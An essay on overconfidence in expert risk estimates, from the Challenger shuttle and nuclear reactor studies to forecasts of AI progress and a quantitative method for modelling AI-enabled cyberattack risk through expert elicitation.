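Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. If one more unexpected problem arose in the next 250,000 seconds, the chance of one would be 1 in 500 per engine in a 500-second mission, not counting problems that engineers already knew about.

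Management's risk estimate for the engines was as low as its lowest estimate for the whole shuttle, so the other parts would have had to add no risk. It is hard to see how anyone could have reached both estimates by adding up the risks of the parts. Very high confidence is often unjustified in experiments too. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants were wrong 10% of the time when they gave odds of at least a million to one that they were right.

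The shuttle's first 24 flights were weak evidence for management's estimate of the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 would be safe, so their success favoured management's estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. The loss of Challenger on the 25th mission then favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000.

NASA also treated some near misses as successes. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets. The erosion on one flight was a third as deep as a cut that had made a ring fail in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. Feynman found that standards for the main engines had slipped similarly. Inspectors had found cracks in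 turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and that time then became the limit for using the blades.

The engineers may have had less foresight than it appears, because Feynman interviewed them after the accident, when 1 in 100 was easier to believe. Their figure may also have been partly lucky. Columbia was lost because foam from its external tank damaged the wing of the orbiter (the part that carried the crew), and Feynman hadn't studied the tank or the orbiter.

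### Solar prices and physical constants

In 2009 and 2010, seven energy experts were too sure that solar electricity would stay expensive. They gave probability distributions for its cost in 2030, but by 2019 the price had already fallen to between 3.2 and 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, which none of the seven distributions included, according to Morgan.

This was one surprise rather than seven, since all the experts were forecasting the same quantity. An example from Slovic and colleagues has the same limitation. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. If the errors were independent, the chance of seven well-calibrated engineers all missing would be 1 in 128, but these engineers may all have relied on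 the same theory.

Reviews of many forecasts are better evidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), the source of the solar example, reports that such reviews often find serious overconfidence, with too many outcomes outside the forecast ranges.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined the history of measurements in physics and found that scientists had consistently understated their errors. In one of several cases, the official range for the speed of light excluded today's value for a long period. A single case would prove little, because physicists often report a range of one standard deviation, which misses the true value about a third of the time even when the error is estimated correctly.

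Physics is a useful comparison because measurements are plentiful and no launch decision depends on a physical constant being low. Physicists still had trouble allowing for systematic errors, which affect every measurement made with the same method and don't shrink with repetition. Overprecision can therefore occur without commercial pressure or much novelty.

### How organisations can add to the biases

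An organisation can be overconfident even if its members aren't. Suppose ten equally skilled analysts estimate the chance of an accident, and their estimates typically miss by a factor of ten, as often too high as too low. The lowest estimate will typically be about 35 times too low. If managers promote the analyst who gave it and adopt that estimate, the official figure will be much too reassuring. Promoting people who sound certain would similarly favour narrow uncertainty ranges. Teaching every analyst to state uncertainty honestly wouldn't prevent the low official figure, because their best estimates would still differ. This example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence here that NASA chose its managers this way.

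Organisations also reuse old numbers. A person who copies a figure from an earlier report may not exercise any judgement, unlike someone swayed by an anchor. The Reactor Safety Study examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding uncertainty for the differences. Many of those reactors lacked an automatic pump shut-off that reduced one of the calculated risks tenfold. Lewis and colleagues also complained that the study's summary, by far its most widely read part, didn't emphasise the uncertainty enough. Readers of the summary could easily repeat its risk figure without the range.

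The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo described a third problem in 1993, which is forecasting a project from its own plan and details (the "inside view") rather than from how similar projects turned out (the "outside view"). Kahneman had once been on a team that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished the curriculum after eight years.

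Individuals also take the inside view of their own work. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, a week longer than they had predicted for the worst case. Organisations can make the problem worse by having the people who know the plan best make the forecast, because they may know little about other projects. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976, were certain that they had solved its problems. Slovic and colleagues point out that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled, and that engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure.

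People can always object that no earlier case is similar enough to a new technology, as NASA officials did about unmanned rockets. One way to answer this objection is to do as Feynman did, starting from the imperfect record and then allowing for specific differences, such as more careful inspection. His estimate was rough, but much closer to the shuttle's eventual record than management's figure was.

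Incentives can change what people report without changing what they believe. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* asks whether NASA was overconfident or just needed to appear so. Feynman left both possibilities open. The main-engine estimates suggest that incentives had some influence, since the manufacturer's engineers estimated a risk of failure 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did, and the independent adviser's estimate was the highest. Better knowledge of the engines could also explain part of the manufacturer's confidence. If managers privately agreed with the engineers at Marshall, training in calibration would not have changed the official figure.

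Incentives also affect how people respond to criticism. According to a summary by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the reactor study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound objections. Lewis and colleagues thought that part of the commission's staff had developed a "siege mentality", and regretted how long those staff had defended the control-rod calculation. But incentives can also push risk estimates upward. The same reviewers found that regulators' habit of making cautious assumptions had influenced the whole study. They also criticised an arbitrary statistical adjustment that had raised the study's risk estimate, and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

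### Cases picked because they went wrong

Writers on overconfidence remember Challenger and the Teton Dam because they ended in disaster. Suppose engineers make 1,000 separate claims that a structure is safe, each with 98% confidence, and are perfectly calibrated. About 20 of the structures will fail. Someone who studies only those failures will see engineers who were nearly certain and wrong every time, although none were overconfident. Management's estimate for the shuttle was so extreme that bad luck is not a plausible excuse for it, but a collection of disasters can't show how often experts are overconfident or whether they are more overconfident about new technologies. Answering those questions would require forecasts about both new and mature technologies, including forecasts that came true.

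Hindsight makes the selected cases look more avoidable than they were. Yudkowsky cites an experiment about a city that had to decide whether to guard against a flood. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions, but 57% of those who also knew that a flood had happened thought it so likely that the city had been negligent. He also argues that to prevent the Challenger accident without hindsight, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the O-rings.

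The Reactor Safety Study may have overestimated a risk. Drawing on reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power industry, the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc. concluded in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. Another EPRI report, *WASH-1400* (1981), compared the study's predictions with experience and found that the error bars were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so. The industry had an obvious interest in lower estimates. Three Mile Island doesn't settle the question, because the core melted earlier than the central estimate suggested but little radiation escaped.

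The risks of genetic engineering may also have been overestimated. In the 1970s, leading researchers said publicly that new organisms might escape from laboratories. Slovic and colleagues report that the researchers soon regretted this, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Scientists have since used the techniques for about half a century without the feared disasters. This suggests that the fears were excessive, though the safety rules that researchers adopted may have prevented some accidents. Overestimates are harder to find than underestimates because there is no accident to prompt an investigation.

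## AI forecasts scored against outcomes

Organisers of forecasting tournaments write the questions before anyone knows the answers, and they score both the forecasts that came true and those that didn't, so the results don't depend on hand-picked disasters. Since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts about AI that researchers can now check. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in one laboratory trial.

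### The 2022 tournament

The 169 experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

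| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

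If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But better language models raise all these scores together, so someone who misjudged the models in 2022 would miss four times for one reason. If a single cause decided all four results, the chance of all four happening would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The actual joint probability is somewhere between these extremes. Four related surprises are far weaker evidence of poor judgement than four independent ones would be.

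The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to underestimate new technology therefore can't explain the AI results.

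Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, a person completely anchored on the latest figure would have done at least as well as the typical participant.

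Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend. Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person but leaves errors that everyone shares. If half the variance of a typical forecast's error is shared, the average of 89 forecasts will still have an error about 71% as large as a single forecast's. Pooling therefore does little to correct a mistake as widespread as underestimating AI.

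The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks deserve more trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of any long-term risk, including extinction. With so few questions, luck explains part of anyone's score, which could hide a weak relationship. For now, a company can't settle an argument about catastrophic risk by checking which side has the better short-term record.

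### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In another study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

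Misjudging when a model will reach that level can cause a large error in the risk estimate. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that a model will reach it in time, and puts the epidemic risk at 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it doesn't. The overall estimate is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17%, or about 0.3%. Once a model reaches the level, the same expert should report 1.5%, about five times the first estimate, without having changed their view of how dangerous such a model would be.

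Timing also matters because safeguards take time to put in place. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A government that expected the danger after 2030 could reasonably have planned to pass such a law by 2030, which would have been years too late.

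However, nobody has checked the 1.5%, which is a judgement about how a test score translates into real-world effects. A later trial suggests that forecasters can overestimate how closely the two are connected. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the AI models available in summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

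Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the outcome.

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
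| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about four successful novices in the group with AI and five in the group without it, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But the gap between the result and the median forecast of 27% is too large to be due to chance. With four successes out of 77, the 95% range for the true success rate with AI is roughly 1% to 13%.

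The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. They also overestimated how well the novices without AI would do. They may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for beginners, in which case they misjudged people more than AI.

The result had a small effect on views of the wider danger. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates also moved closer together after people saw the result and each other's forecasts, but nobody will know for years whether they became more accurate.

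Models from the same period matched expert virologists on a written test but gave novices no measurable help with laboratory work. A company that used the test score to measure danger would have expected models to reach that score later than they did, and might then have concluded too quickly that they were dangerous.

### One-year forecasts with stated ranges

None of these studies gives hit rates for people's ranges, but a survey by the website AI Digest does. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), and 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They could add an 80% range to each forecast, and 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question did so. The table uses the scores in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

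| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Hit rate of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
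| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Of all 906 ranges, 77.5% contained the actual outcome, close to the stated 80%. People in the general-knowledge experiments did much worse. The forecasters had an easier task in some ways, because they were predicting only one year ahead and could see each test's past scores. Those who gave ranges may also have been more careful than those who didn't. The 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, several of which depend on the same models.

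The pattern within the table bears on whether ignorance makes overprecision worse. On the five tests, the pooled hit rate was 81%. On revenue and public opinion, it was 65%. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. If so, their ranges should have been wider there, and they weren't wide enough. This fits the thesis, though two questions are a thin basis for it. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the hit rate for that question may have changed.)

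Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for the same rise for autonomy, and both happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median was 30% for a rise from medium to high, which also happened. Many respondents had thought that models would struggle to give non-experts meaningful help. However, the ratings are OpenAI's judgments of its own models, so this rise doesn't conflict with Active Site's trial as the results of a second trial could.

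These 421 people were an unusual sample because AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They expected fast progress, which may be why their median forecasts for the tests were good in a year when most other groups' forecasts were too low. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about the tests than those who expected them later.

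### The expert panel

Professional standing did not prevent larger errors. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For most quantities, panellists give a median and a range that should contain the answer half the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more.

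The score reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had joined the panel and predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

AI overtook the panel's forecasts of programming skill even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four leading models before it had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. Luck could therefore explain part of the jump, but hardly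 all of it, and Todd gives an even higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

By spring 2026, the panellists had seen several such misses. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, they forecast the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that both groups expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey closed.

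The same post shows that panellists changed their longer-term views only slightly. They twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Over nine months, the average expected rating rose by 0.20 among experts who answered both times and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower. Such small changes are not necessarily a mistake, since fast progress on tests may be weak evidence of AI's importance to society.

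### A Millennium problem

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven "Millennium Problems" and offered a million dollars for each solution. Mathematicians had solved only one by September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours (Metz, *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, 2026). In November, AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

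In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, which has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, AI researchers put this kind of achievement about 30 years away. Todd gives their median date for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium problem as about 2054. The previous round, in 2023, had put it 27 years away, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported. The expected date had therefore moved a few years later while the event was coming close.

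The 2054 date looks odd because the same researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two dates aren't strictly contradictory, because machines could outperform mathematicians and still fail at problems that had defeated mathematicians for a century. But when the researchers were asked when machines could automate every occupation, the date became 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says the researchers who ran it could not fully explain the 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098.

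AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take its survey and analysed 1,580 responses. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The responses may therefore have excluded the people who knew most about unreleased models.

LEAP's experts appeared to do better on mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This forecast counts as a modest success if it is scored only on whether the event happened by the deadline, but it looks worse on timing. Assuming the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% for the first year. By the same calculation, a researcher whose median date was 2054 gave about 4% to a solution within 21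 months. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027.

These three answers address much the same question, so they count as one surprise. But they do show how a distant deadline can hide a surprise. A risk assessor who says a capability is "more likely than not by 2040" may sound open-minded and still have almost ruled it out for the year it arrives.

### People who expected faster progress

Todd concluded that company leaders were the main group to overestimate the pace of progress, and only slightly. Most of what they said would happen within six months happened within six to 18. That is still an error of up to a factor of three, and a regulator who took the leaders' dates literally would have acted early. LEAP's experts had been much more doubtful, giving an average 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, the one closest to some leaders' claims.

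Leaders of AI companies have seen models that outsiders haven't, which helps them forecast. But they also have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, so their record doesn't show that they are better judges than outsiders. Their public predictions seldom give a range of dates, so nobody can calculate how often the outcome falls within the predicted range.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has also held up fairly well. According to Todd, events have moved at 70% to 90% of its speed. Its revenue forecast was still too low. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

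Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he finds none. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests more consistently than they underestimated the consequences. They did, however, clearly underestimate revenue.

### Low forecasts or narrow ranges

An outcome can fall outside a range because the range is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. Suppose a group's 80% ranges are the right width but their centres are one standard deviation too low. They will contain the outcome about 60% of the time, and nearly all the misses will be above the range. Ranges with correct centres that are 35% too narrow will also contain the outcome about 60% of the time, but their misses will fall equally on both sides. Telling the two problems apart therefore requires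 recording whether each miss was above or below the range, as well as the hit rate.

The errors in forecasts of AI capabilities suggest mainly that the central estimates were too low. The tournament's four AI results, the virology test, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all came in higher or earlier than the typical forecast. In the one-year survey, however, the median forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the forecast ranges were nearly wide enough.

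Todd's own record shows how easy it is to misread a few misses. Of the five forecasts for which he gave ranges, three outcomes fell inside the range or seemed likely to, and the other two were far above it. If these were the panel's usual ranges, they should have contained the outcome only half the time, so his 60% hit rate is slightly better than expected. It is more worrying that both misses were on the same side, but with two misses that happens half the time by chance.

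Low central forecasts and narrow ranges are overlapping faults. Forecasters can't know in advance that their central forecast is too low, but they can allow for the possibility by widening their range. A superforecaster who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance both expected slow progress and left little room for being wrong about it.

Errors repeated over time are more informative than several errors made at once, because later forecasters can learn from earlier ones. The people who answered in 2025 and 2026 knew that AI had beaten earlier expectations, and could have corrected for it. The AI Impacts surveys show a similar drift. The median date for machines that outperform people at everything was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters should update on new information, but the direction of their updates shouldn't be predictable in advance. Three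 moves in the same direction suggest that the forecasts were systematically too late, but they are not conclusive, particularly since different people answered each time.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that experts just keep placing such machines 15 to 25 years ahead. The surveys don't fit that description well, because the predicted wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Researchers were changing their minds about the date rather than repeating the same interval.

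Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016, 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts about six years later and found them about right overall. The underestimates come mostly from forecasts made since 2022, and a few years of unusually fast progress could explain them even if forecasters have no lasting bias.

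### Anchoring on past progress

People who anchor on past rates of progress will underestimate a technology that speeds up. Todd explains his own errors in a similar way. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or the older, slower trend would return. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued.

But a sensible person who thinks both trends are equally likely should forecast halfway between them, according to the averaging formula for anchoring. To show that Todd was biased, one would have to show that the evidence in early 2025 already favoured the faster trend.

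He also admits to a mistake about arithmetic. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath is an example of how much the choice of scale matters. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, or about three points a month. Nine more months at that rate would have brought it to about 67%. Another method is to extend the trend in the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one missed. The odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69, a factor of about 34 in 13 months. Nine more months of the same growth would have brought them to about 8, or a score of 89%. The actual score was 94%. Someone who extends a trend in points will look anchored on the past when they have actually chosen the wrong curve, though the better curve is easier to pick in hindsight.

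Several forecasters started from an outdated revenue figure. AI Digest's survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but the figure for OpenAI was from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure supplied. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure gives $21.8 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the actual revenue of $30.4 billion. Epoch AI also suspects that the old figure anchored forecasts, but attributes more of the error to how fast revenue grew.

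LEAP's panellists were twice shown a starting value that was too low. Murphy and colleagues asked how much of Americans' working time generative AI would assist and gave a starting value of 2%. The economists who had produced that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. By Todd's account, most forecasters expected about 4% for the end of 2025, roughly double the value they were shown, and the result was 5.7%. Doubling the revised value would have given 8.2%, an overestimate. On the time horizon, the survey started from 1.5 hours, although by Todd's dating a model had reached three hours in April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours, about 2.3 times the starting value. The same growth from 3.1 hours would have given a forecast of about 7 hours.

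In these cases, the forecasters may have judged growth better than their forecasts suggest. But multiplying an outdated figure by a reasonable growth rate is not quite anchoring in the psychologists' sense, because the forecasters had good reason to believe the figure, and correcting it would remove the error. Whether or not this counts as anchoring, an AI company that starts its assessment from the last model's published score may be using a figure that its own unreleased model has already exceeded.

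Other results are evidence against anchoring. For several weeks, AI Digest's survey showed respondents an outdated SWE-Bench Verified score of 55% instead of 71.7%, yet the median forecast was still too high. Forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low, but many of the respondents who gave reasons had not extrapolated from past scores. They argued that the test was hard or that companies would avoid reporting high scores. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament would have done better if they had followed past trends more closely, and their climate technology forecasts were much too far from the latest figures.

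The FrontierMath forecasts are close to a natural experiment because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. Forecasters clearly raised their forecasts in response, and went slightly too far, but most of the increase was justified because the new score was the most relevant evidence anyone had.

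None of the studies in this section gave forecasters random numbers to consider, as a standard anchoring experiment would, so they can't distinguish anchoring from reasonable use of evidence.

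## Expert elicitation for AI risk models

To estimate a risk such as the yearly ransomware damage added by an AI model, analysts combine many smaller estimates, most of which come from experts. Researchers can check a forecast of a benchmark score within a year or two, but a risk estimate like this is harder to check because nobody sees how the same year would have gone without the model.

The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but doesn't define the term. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on which methods qualify. They take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, which reviewers found had greatly understated its uncertainty. They also write that well-calibrated expert estimates are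 still hard to get.

### How a test score becomes a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method developed at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Analysts first choose scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They split each scenario into factors and estimate a baseline for every factor, meaning its value if attackers had no useful AI. Next they pick a benchmark whose tasks resemble the attacker's work. Experts then estimate each factor again, assuming that attackers have an AI model that can solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. In the last step, a computer combines the estimates. For deliberate misuse, the formula is

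expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is a ransomware attack by a criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million. The group breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its web software, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The baseline is ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year.

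An attempt succeeds only if every step does. The main steps and their baseline chances are getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining administrator rights (70%), spreading through the network (65%) and encrypting the data (80%). Leaving out steps that nearly always work, the chance of success is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.11

At that rate the ten groups would succeed about 220 times a year.

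Small errors compound when the chances are multiplied. Suppose an AI model raises each of the five chances by 10 percentage points, which doubles the overall chance of success to 23%. If experts stay too close to the baselines and raise each chance by only 5 points, they get 16%. They miss more than half of the increase, although each answer is off by only 5 points.

The baselines also rest on a series of judgements. The analysts estimated ten groups by first assuming that there are 700 criminal affiliates worldwide and that about 200 of them are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. For the low and high estimates of 1 and 40 groups, they changed the percentages but kept the 700. Combining several pessimistic or optimistic percentages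 widens the range, but an error in the 700 would shift all three estimates together.

The analysts made three rough calculations of the number of attempts per year, which gave 150, 350 and 400. They settled on 200 as their best guess, set the low end at roughly a third of that, and chose 500 for the high end because it was above all three results. Tversky and Kahneman blamed narrow ranges on this procedure of starting from a best guess and moving outward, although the analysts did move a long way, by a factor of about 2.5 in each direction.

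Models of this kind often include a "leak", a small probability that an attack succeeds by a route nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is important but set it to zero for simplicity. Their scenarios also favour attacks that have been common in the past. Both decisions leave no room for outcomes nobody listed.

### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

The experts in the cyber study followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). This is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, see the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each studied the ransomware model and its baselines and made a first set of estimates alone. The experts then discussed their estimates and reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, after which each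 made final estimates without having to reach a consensus.

In each round, every expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For each estimate, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. This format was meant to reduce overconfidence. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, calculated the total damage, and repeated this many times. Because each run used a single expert's answers, disagreement between experts widened the final range instead of averaging out.

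The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities, but not about probabilities, grew as the AI model in the question became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may only reflect the scales, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A 60% chance of getting in can rise by at most two-thirds, whereas the number of attackers could rise tenfold. Closer agreement on probabilities is therefore poor evidence that the experts knew more about them.

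The experts' estimates of total damage also had longer upper tails at higher levels of AI capability. The experts were evidently less sure about systems nobody had seen, as good calibration requires. No one can tell whether they widened their ranges enough, because there are no true values from which to calculate a hit rate.

Murray and colleagues checked experts' confidence indirectly. They reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should be less sure of it and give a wider range. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts, so some may have been consistently overconfident or underconfident. However, a low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, because an expert who knows something the others don't would be right to give an unusual estimate with a narrow range.

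Two experts gave odd-looking answers. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, although AI was supposed to be helping the attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the baseline, in which case it did not act as an anchor. The other gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of capability. That expert may have stuck to their first answer or believed that AI makes no difference to that factor. Several experts argued, for instance, that what a company can afford limits the ransom however skilled the attacker is.

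### Which numbers could have anchored them

The experts saw many numbers before they gave their own. Most carried real information, so following them was partly justified.

| Number the expert saw | Possible effect | Could the study detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for each factor | Estimates of AI's effect that are too small | No, because all nine experts saw the same baselines |
| Statistics on past attacks | Future attacks that look too much like past ones | No, for the same reason |
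| Five tasks ranked by difficulty | Estimates that rise steadily whether or not they should | No, because everyone saw the tasks together |
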